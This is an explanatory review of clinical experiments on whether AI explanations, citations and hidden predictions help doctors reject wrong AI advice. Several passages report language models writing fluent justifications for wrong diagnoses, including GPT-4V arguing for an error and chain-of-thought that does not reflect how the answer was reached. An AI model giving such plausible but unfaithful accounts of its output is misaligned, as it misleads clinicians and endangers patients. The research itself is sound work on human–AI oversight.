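Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, worked with the same kind of image as the Michigan team. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each doctor read eight real chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and for two of the eight, chosen at random for each participant, the suggestion was wrong. Human experts had prepared all of the advice. The researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, which made no difference to accuracy. (Radiologists did rate the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it. They followed it just as often.)

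Each wrong diagnosis came with plausible findings that would support it if the doctor accepted them. These findings gave doctors a reason to believe the error, whereas the heatmap in the Michigan experiment could lead an attentive reader to doubt the score.

Radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 38 points more accurate. The paper's counts of doctors who got both or neither of their wrong-advice cases right imply that radiologists rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other doctors about 38%. Even these figures are generous, because the researchers counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, whatever diagnosis the doctor gave instead.

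Every participant in the 2021 experiment saw both the findings and the diagnosis, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. No one read the X-rays without advice, so some doctors may have missed the correct diagnosis even without it. Several cases involved known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart.

Two years later, the group gave 222 doctors only correct advice, with or without a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency medicine doctors. The 3.4-point increase among radiologists was not statistically significant.

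When all the advice is right, anything that makes doctors more willing to agree will raise their accuracy. This result therefore doesn't show whether the mark improved doctors' judgment by helping them see the disease or merely made the advice look authoritative. To find out, the researchers would have had to put the mark on some wrong diagnoses as well.

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two styles of explanation for AI advice on X-rays. Local explanations point to features of the image being read, while the global explanations in this study used prototypes, or typical examples. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* that radiologists with local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without being aware of the influence. Greater receptiveness helps only when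 the advice is right, so a hospital with a biased model could do worse with the style of explanation that works better on average.

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with either an unexplained AI or an explained one. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was significantly higher with explanations (83.8%) than without them (79.1%). Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If that rate is the study's sensitivity, the whole gain came from specificity, which must have risen from about 68% to about 77%. Clinicians in the Michigan experiment needed this kind of help ruling out disease but did not get it, since the biased models there mainly led them to diagnose disease in people who did not have it.

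The difference in tasks may explain part of the contrast. A lung lesion is in one place, so a radiologist who is shown the location can look there and judge whether the AI is right. Pneumonia and heart failure are harder to confirm or rule out by inspecting one spot, especially for a hospital physician who reads fewer X-rays than a radiologist. The result also pools all 50 images, so the explanations may have helped a great deal when the AI was right and not at all when it was wrong.

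### A faulty explanation of sound advice

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test that left the AI's recommended dose unchanged and made only the explanation faulty, whereas the experiments with planted errors described so far made the advice itself wrong.

Eight Chinese clinicians recommended insulin doses for hospital patients, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and a list of the factors behind it. A panel of three specialists set the reference dose. The average error was 1.14 units for clinicians alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the explanation added. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant.

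In ten further tests of the same kind, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the factors, so that a low blood sugar reading might appear as a reason to raise the dose. Experts checked that none of the resulting items could make sense, even for a rare patient. The benefit the researchers had seen with good explanations shrank and in some cases reversed. Junior doctors, with one to three years of experience, were the most vulnerable.

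If clinicians had looked only at the AI's number, the shuffling would have changed nothing. The result is therefore evidence against the most obvious account of the Michigan findings, that clinicians ignored the explanations, but it is weak evidence because the experiment had only eight clinicians and ten cases. The measure of benefit also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a doctor who gave the right dose but felt less sure of it could be counted as harmed.

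If some of the doctors noticed that the reasons were nonsense and trusted the dose less as a result, they did what advocates of explanations hope for, but it led them away from good advice. A bad explanation is evidence of bad advice only if the explanation is faithful to the model, and the usual methods only approximate the model. Faulty explanations are not rare outside experiments either. When specialists reviewed the insulin system's normal output, they judged 52.5% of the items in the original version to be fully correct, and 74.3% after the team had built medical knowledge into the method. About one item in four in the improved version still named the wrong factor or gave its direction or size wrongly.

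### Mammograms, brain scans and breast images

The closest thing to a second test of the Michigan question is a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' overreliance on the AI's incorrect suggestions. The Michigan researchers had suggested that other clinicians might understand image explanations better than their own participants did, but heatmaps did not protect these radiologists either. However, the mammography researchers made the explanations by hand, so their experiment could not show what happens when a heatmap shows how a biased model actually works.

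Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumors on 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of it ended up wrong. In a smaller study, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time across several styles of explanation, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that the AI misclassified.

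Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The wrong advice came from the natural errors of a real model with 81% accuracy. Clinicians got about 74% right when they saw only the model's label. Adding probabilities made no difference, but accuracy fell by about 7 points when an outline of the suspected tumor was added.

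That is a large drop, but the design makes it hard to attribute to the outlines. Every participant went through the conditions in the same order, ten images at a time, so the outlines always came after 30 other images. Fatigue would have produced a similar decline. An outline is also a slightly odd explanation, since it shows where the system located the tumor but not why it classified the tumor as malignant.

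*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used an AI, with several kinds of explanation, to judge how far a cancer had spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch errors there, but it didn't let them check how the system had got from the lesions to a stage.

### Consistent bias, scattered errors and what the explanation revealed

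Only the Michigan team planted a consistent bias. Jacobs and colleagues spread their errors across patients and labeled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians would not form a general view of the tool's accuracy. In their 2021 study, Gaube and colleagues drew the two wrong cases at random for each doctor. Hedman and colleagues used the same three images for everyone. The breast imaging model in the study by Rezaeian and colleagues may well have had systematic faults, as real models do, but the researchers did not design the study around them.

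A consistent bias should be easier to notice than scattered errors, because the explanation goes wrong in the same way each time. The scattered-error experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a doctor who used one biased tool for a year would eventually notice the bias. The Michigan experiment also provides little evidence about this, because three patients are too few to show the effect of a year's use.

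The content of the explanation probably matters more than the pattern of the errors. The Michigan heatmaps showed that the model had a bad reason for its diagnosis. The findings in the 2021 chest X-ray study supported the wrong diagnosis, and the features in the antidepressant study neither exposed a bad reason nor supported the wrong advice. Only the Michigan experiment gave clinicians an explanation that should have prevented overreliance, though people often cite these experiments together as showing that explanations fail to prevent it.

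The figures in the table are changes in accuracy in percentage points, except those from the antidepressant study, which are in hundredths of its 0-to-1 score. The last three columns give the effect of adding the explanation to the same kind of advice.

| Experiment | Explanation | Wrong advice alone, against no AI | Effect of explanation: right advice | Effect of explanation: wrong advice | Effect of explanation: all advice |
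|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Heatmap | −11.3 | +1.5 | +2.3 | |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Patient features | −5.9 | +0.3 | −3.6 | |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Prescribing rules | −5.9 | −0.4 | +2.9 | |
| Hedman and colleagues | None | −16 | | | |
| Gaube and colleagues (2023), radiologists | Mark on X-ray | | +3.4 | | |
| Gaube and colleagues (2023), other doctors | Mark on X-ray | | +5.7 | | |
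| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* | Explained AI output | | | | +4.7 |
| Neurosurgeons, in Ud Din and colleagues | Heatmap | | | | +0.8 |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Tumor outline | | | | −7.3 |

The 4.7-point gain in the lung lesion study is in the last column because it covers right and wrong advice combined. None of the explanations in the table had a statistically significant effect when the advice was known to be wrong. The three significant effects, none of which was specific to wrong advice, were the gain among non-radiologists who received only right advice, the gain in the lung lesion study, and the loss with tumor outlines.

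### How good the evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The typical study was tiny, with a median of ten clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias and 31 as having a high risk. (They rated 13 more as moderate, which brings the total to 52, so they must have counted one study twice or made a slip.)

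A low-risk rating does not guarantee a strong experiment. The tumor outline study was rated low risk despite its fixed order of conditions. A study with 118 participants who were not medical experts was also rated low risk, and it is the only one of the 51 studies that both randomly assigned participants to separate groups and planned its sample size in advance. The reviewers' scale gives considerable weight to the number of participants, and any study with fewer than ten clinicians is automatically rated high risk.

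The review also omits the Michigan experiment, possibly because the review's search required terms for surveys or questionnaires. The experiment had 457 participants, more than half as many as the 861 clinicians in the review's 51 studies combined.

The studies' choice of measures is a bigger problem than their size. Thirty-three of them explicitly measured trust, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two of the six found that explanations helped, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. More trust is desirable when the model is good, but not when it is biased. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies that was not limited to images, likewise found that explanations increased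 clinicians' trust and could do so even when the recommendations were incorrect.

Both positive safety results came from designs that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such designs work because clinicians have to weigh the options instead of just looking at a highlighted region. That is plausible, but a gain of about two percentage points among 16 clinicians is weak evidence for it.

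## Experiments with planted errors in language-model explanations

The explanations described so far were mostly heatmaps, outlines and short lists of patient data. The Michigan researchers suggested that words might work better than a picture, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write an explanation for any case. Four later experiments tested AI advice that came with text. Only one used planted errors, while the other three used mistakes the AI had made by itself.

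### What text adds to a heatmap

A heatmap leaves the reader to decide whether the highlighted area was a good reason for the model's output, whereas text can argue for the answer. For example, a model biased by weight might wrongly give a high heart failure score to the mock patient from the Michigan group's later experiment, a 70-year-old smoker with a BMI of 52. A heatmap would highlight her body fat. A language model asked to justify the same score could truthfully write that she is newly short of breath, needs oxygen and takes Coreg, a heart failure drug, even though the score was high because of her weight and not for any of those reasons.

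Text can also be wrong in more ways. It can mention a finding that is not in the image, describe a normal laboratory result as high, or draw a conclusion that does not follow from correct findings. But a doctor can check each of these claims against the record, while a yellow patch on an X-ray gives the doctor nothing so specific to check. It is not obvious in advance whether text makes wrong advice easier or harder to reject.

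Chain-of-thought is text that sets out a language model's answer as a series of reasoning steps. It does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that its resemblance to human reasoning can lead readers to credit the model with understanding and defer to it. They would actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. However, they did not test their argument with an experiment, and they acknowledge that step-by-step text does not necessarily increase deference.

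### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources.

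The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored every answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

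These averages include the three cases that the researchers left alone. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted loss on the three altered cases was about 28 points. Some of the physicians never looked at the advice, either. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which describes the danger as a "fluency trap". If the errors affected only the people who consulted it, the loss among them was around 40 points. (This is a rough calculation, and people who choose to consult an AI may differ from those who do not.)

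The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference compares physicians given good advice with physicians given partly bad advice. The comparable figure from the Michigan study is the 14.2-point gap between the standard and biased models, not the 11.3-point fall from baseline. The two numbers are close by coincidence, since the studies scored different things and planted different errors. The trial also cannot show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse overall than they would have done unaided.

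The scoring may have enlarged the effect. Physicians who copied ChatGPT's evidence and next steps into their answers would gain points when the text was sound and lose them when it was flawed, whether or not it had changed their minds about the diagnosis. But copying can't explain the whole effect, because the physicians' top diagnoses also got worse.

The training evidently did not make physicians immune, but since everyone had received it, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Nor can it show whether the text did any harm beyond that of the wrong diagnosis, because no group saw a wrong diagnosis with the reasons removed. (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial from the same group, tested a remedy, which the next section covers.)

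### Whether the machine matters

According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial aimed to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. Doctors also make more errors when they receive a wrong laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken opinion, and nobody would call that automation bias.

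The objection is right about what the trial can establish. Both groups received advice from the same AI, so comparing them can show the effect of the errors but not the effect of the source. To separate the two, researchers would need to give physicians the same flawed text, telling some that the recommendations came from ChatGPT and others that they came from an experienced colleague.

If the flawed text lowered scores by 14 points in both groups, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right, at least for advice of this kind. If it lowered scores by 14 points when attributed to ChatGPT but by only 6 when attributed to the colleague, the 8-point difference would be due to the attribution to ChatGPT.

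Even then, the researchers would need two more groups, one given correct advice attributed to ChatGPT and the other given the same advice attributed to a colleague. Physicians might follow ChatGPT more often than a colleague whether it is right or wrong, which would be sensible if they had good reason to think it more accurate. It would be more worrying if ChatGPT's name led physicians to accept more wrong advice but not more correct advice.

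The closest existing evidence favors the objection. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors were equally accurate whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a radiologist. However, the advice was much shorter than a typical ChatGPT answer. Changing only the label also wouldn't capture every difference between a language model and a colleague, since colleagues hesitate, say they are not sure, and sometimes decline to answer. If the harm comes from ChatGPT writing with equal polish when it is right and when it is wrong, the same text would do as much harm under a colleague's name, and changing the label would show no effect of the machine. Detecting that effect would require another group that received wrong advice written by a colleague in their own words.

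This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger, since an AI that gives wrong advice is a problem for a hospital either way. If doctors defer to machines in particular, reminding them that machines make mistakes might help. If they respond as anyone would to wrong information, whatever its source, the hospital has to reduce the number of errors or give doctors an independent way to check the advice.

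### Skin images with heatmaps, similar cases or text

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a written explanation with a heatmap. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

The 623 lay participants looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, because each of their 12 photographs could show any of 34 conditions and they had to type in their three most likely diagnoses.

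The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of AI advice. One gave only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The other three each added one thing to this: a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The AI made the errors itself, but the team chose the photographs so that it would be wrong on exactly two of the 12 for each lay person and on about 2.5 for each physician.

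The explanations came from a different AI than the diagnoses. The team sent each diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, and asked it only to explain that diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V therefore wrote a justification for the error. It rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. For example, when the diagnostic AI called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign. Such text could not show why the diagnostic AI had made the mistake, whereas a heatmap is at least calculated from that model.

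The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the advice.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heatmap neither helped nor harmed lay people much. Text made them follow the AI more, and when the AI was wrong, text did more harm than the diagnosis alone, a statistically significant difference. The quality of the reasons did not explain their response. When the AI was right, text that dermatologists had rated as poor still produced a larger gain than poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar images. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that fluency can make a diagnosis seem more reasonable without making it more likely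 to be right.

Lay people were nevertheless most accurate overall with the text, because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. Compared with the diagnosis alone, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, text raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A systematically biased model could easily be right that often, and the explanation would then lower accuracy by 6.5 points on the patients the model gets wrong while raising the average.

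### Why the physicians seemed to resist

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and his coauthors conclude that physicians test an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. This may well be true, but the experiment supports it less than it seems to.

On their own, the physicians named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time. They do not normally diagnose one of dozens of skin conditions from a single photograph, with no history or examination. If that rate also held for the roughly 380 images shown with wrong advice, they would have been right on about 44 of them without help, or about 11 for each of the four kinds of explanation. Wrong advice could reduce accuracy only on those images. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis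 had followed bad advice, but the switch did not change accuracy. Accuracy had more room to fall in the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues, where participants started at 41% on the misleading images.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence for the value of experience, since both groups faced the same difficult images. However, one of the measures behind it partly reflects how bad participants are at the task. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of getting all two or three such images wrong and being counted as deferential. The same problem weakens the finding that deferential participants did worse before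 they saw the advice, from which the researchers infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the written explanation and by 25.8 with the diagnosis alone. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That is true of the averages, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that the difference was not statistically significant. The text's one benefit was that physicians who saw it were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, whereas without AI their confidence had little relation to their accuracy.

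### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of events. In half of the conditions, participants gave their own diagnosis, saw the advice, and then answered again. In the other half, they saw the advice from the start, answered, and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order for both groups.

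That is weak support for recommending that clinicians always commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The idea is reasonable, because people who have already written down an answer have a reason to defend it, but this would also make them slower to accept a correction. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic support which found that suggestions helped significantly when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and very little afterwards. If early advice has more influence, that would explain both findings, and the better order would depend on how often the AI is wrong, and for whom.

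### Radiologists with a bare answer, a list or step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The advice contained GPT-4's own errors, which the researchers left in.

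Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those given the single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list. The last two differences were statistically significant. The paper concludes that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. If so, this would be the best evidence yet that explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes.

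| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. "Followed" means only that the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, and some radiologists would have given the same diagnosis without help.

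The last column does not fit the paper's conclusion. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They rejected it far more often than those who saw the list, but that difference is due more to the list than to the reasoning. They did better than the single-diagnosis group because they accepted correct advice more often.

Part of the advantage also came from GPT-4 itself. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy, so the group shown the reasoning received better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, participants' accuracy was 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The researchers object that this removes the cases where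 the advice mattered most. When they instead kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, participants shown the reasoning were still more accurate. So the format may have helped, but by less than 7.2 points.

When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through incorrect reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was correct. If they had been checking the steps, the faulty ones should have made them more hesitant. Perhaps they recognized the diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the reasoning, which would be good practice but would mean that the explanations had little effect on their decisions. In the insulin study, by contrast, doctors did worse when researchers scrambled the reasons for a sound recommendation.

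The most surprising result is that the list seems to have been worse than a single answer, since doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and the FDA's 2022 guidance treated a single answer as the riskier format. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the same list, and radiologists still tended to give the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. The list's errors may also have been more believable, since GPT-4 got seven cases wrong in that format and only four with step-by-step reasoning, and they were not all the same cases.

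The experiment gives only limited support to Lack and colleagues' worry. Step-by-step text did not make the radiologists noticeably more likely to accept wrong advice than a bare answer did. But they had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and were looking at images from their own specialty. The lay people in the skin study had no such knowledge, and text misled them more than anything else did.

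### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A developer can also attach sources to an answer so that a doctor can check it against a textbook or guideline. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw the AI's choice with passages from guidelines or a textbook, and rated whether each passage supported that choice. They could then change their answer. The AI was a language model connected to a search system, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

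People had written the passages, and the AI supplied only its chosen option and the list of sources. A wrong answer could therefore come with text that was entirely accurate but did not establish the answer, for example because it addressed a different question about the right disease.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Behind the improvement was a sharp difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not:

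| | No passage seemed to support the AI | At least one passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer after being wrong | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The rows are the two reliance measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, and the columns differ in whether the physicians thought the cited passages supported the AI's answer. Physicians resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when the passages seemed supportive, compared with 92% when they did not. This difference does not show that citations reduce resistance, because every answer came with citations and the researchers did not randomly assign which ones seemed supportive. A physician who was already unsure and leaning toward the AI's answer would probably have seen support for it more readily than one who was certain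 the AI was wrong. Part of the difference may therefore reflect doubts that the physicians had before they read any passage. The percentages for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

The physicians were also right to take support for the AI's answers seriously. On the questions that three physicians rated, the AI was correct 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% when they did not. The table's second column has 144 decisions in which either the physician or the AI was right at first, and the AI was right in 121 of them. If the physicians had always deferred to the AI, they would have given 121 correct answers in these cases. They gave 101, so they deferred too little by the standard of average accuracy.

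The other 23 decisions are still a concern, particularly if a biased model's errors affect the same kind of patient each time and a plausible citation hides them.

Chanda and colleagues propose testing the effect of citations by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that are merely on the same topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all. For a wrong answer, the supporting passage could only appear to support it. They cite research from outside medicine in which citations raised people's trust in an AI's answers even when the citations were chosen at random, though it measured self-reported trust and did not involve doctors making diagnoses.

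The physicians in this study checked more carefully than most users would. They had to answer alone first, and they could not revise their answer until they had rated every passage, with the relevant sentences already highlighted. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to verify it. A doctor who didn't click through would know that the answer has a source but not whether the source supports it. The study did not measure how often such a doctor would accept a wrong answer.

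## Experiments that withheld, reworded or flagged the AI's advice

An explanation leaves wrong advice on the screen but may give the clinician a reason to reject it. Several research teams have instead hidden the outputs most likely to be wrong, put warnings beside them, or reworded instructions as descriptions.

### Hiding the predictions that were mostly wrong

In selective prediction, an AI system hides outputs that seem unreliable and notifies the user that it has done so. Researchers have often estimated the benefit by simulation, combining doctors' unaided answers with a model's answers to the same cases. This assumes that doctors who know the AI has hidden its answer will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states, using the same three diseases as in the 2023 heatmap experiment.

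The 45 cases came from real patients. The team trained a model on X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics, and this time used the mistakes it made on its own instead of deliberately adding bias. The model made one prediction per disease for each patient, and 75% of the 135 predictions were correct.

The team used the correct diagnoses to pick out by hand 28 predictions on which the model was right only about 10% of the time, and hid those. The other 107, which were 91% accurate, stayed visible. This simulated a detector of unreliable predictions, rather than building one, that catches roughly 25 of the model's 34 errors and hides only three correct predictions. A real detector would have to rely on signs such as the model's uncertainty. It might do much worse with a systematically biased model, which can be wrong without being uncertain. For example, nothing about the 2023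 pneumonia model's high scores for older patients would have marked them as doubtful.

Each clinician diagnosed three patients alone and then six with the model. Three of the six had at least one of the 28 bad predictions. The team randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the words "the model defers to you" in place of each bad score. Before starting, the second group had to correctly answer a question about what deferral meant. The correct answer was that the model may or may not predict that the patient has the condition, and that the clinicians should make their own assessment.

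The results below cover only the conditions with bad predictions.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Patients without the disease whom clinicians diagnosed with it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Patients with the disease whom clinicians missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 38% | 53% | 40% |

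(A revised version of the paper gives slightly lower accuracies: 63%, 53% and 62% for diagnosis, and 62%, 50% and 55% for treatment.)

Clinicians lost ten points of diagnostic accuracy when they saw the bad predictions, and hiding those predictions recovered eight of the ten. The team's significance tests compare each setting with the clinicians' unaided work, which always came first, as it did in 2023. It is fairer to compare the two randomized groups, which scored 56% when the bad predictions were shown and 64% when they were hidden. Each group gave between 450 and 490 answers, so the margin of error on the 8-point difference is at least 6 points. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

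The recovery was smaller for treatment, at five of the 11 points lost. Clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments without AI and 42% when they saw the deferral message, a statistically significant rise. At that rate, 11 more patients in every 100 who needed a treatment would have gone without it. The paper's abstract gives the relative increase, 35%. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but that difference was not significant.

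The team had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as the primary outcome, but the revised paper leads with treatment. The change is defensible, since a wrong diagnosis harms a patient mostly through the treatment that follows. However, treatment is also the outcome where the downside of hiding predictions is clearest, and a researcher who looks at several outcomes is more likely to find a striking one by chance. The preregistered result favors selective prediction more than the treatment result does.

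### Why a missing prediction may count as a negative one

Hiding predictions helped only with patients who did not have the disease. Among patients who had it, clinicians missed 46% of diagnoses when the model deferred and 44% when they saw its bad predictions. A bad prediction for such a patient is usually a low score, so clinicians missed the disease about as often with no score as with one that wrongly suggested it was unlikely.

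Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the disease is absent. Medical displays encourage this habit. Laboratory reports, for example, typically mark abnormal values, and doctors treat unmarked ones as normal. The knowledge check makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, because every clinician in the group had just picked the right definition, but people can understand a message and still be swayed by it.

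The scores that remain on the screen may also influence the clinician. Suppose the model gives a breathless patient a score of 85 for COPD and 20 for pneumonia, but defers on heart failure. The clinician sees a high score for COPD, which would explain the breathlessness, and heart failure may come to mind less easily. The paper describes this as availability bias. If the patient has both diseases, a clinician who stops at COPD won't order diuretics for the heart failure.

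On either account, clinicians should diagnose the hidden disease less often, whether or not the patient has it. The diagnosis figures fit this, since false diagnoses fell from 27% without AI to 21% and missed diagnoses rose. The treatment figures fit less well, because unnecessary treatments stayed about the same.

Third, the paper suggests that a deferral makes the case seem harder and pushes clinicians into slow, analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate the cases slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI). I find this the weakest of the three explanations because confused thinking should produce errors in both directions.

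An experiment outside medicine found no such harm. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in 80 wildlife-camera photographs on which an AI had deferred. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the AI and 61.9% when they knew that it had deferred. The researchers think people took the message as a sign that the image was hard and looked more carefully. Each photograph posed a single question, so there were no other predictions to draw attention away from the missing one. The contrast with the Michigan result is therefore compatible with the availability account, although the participants and the task also differed.

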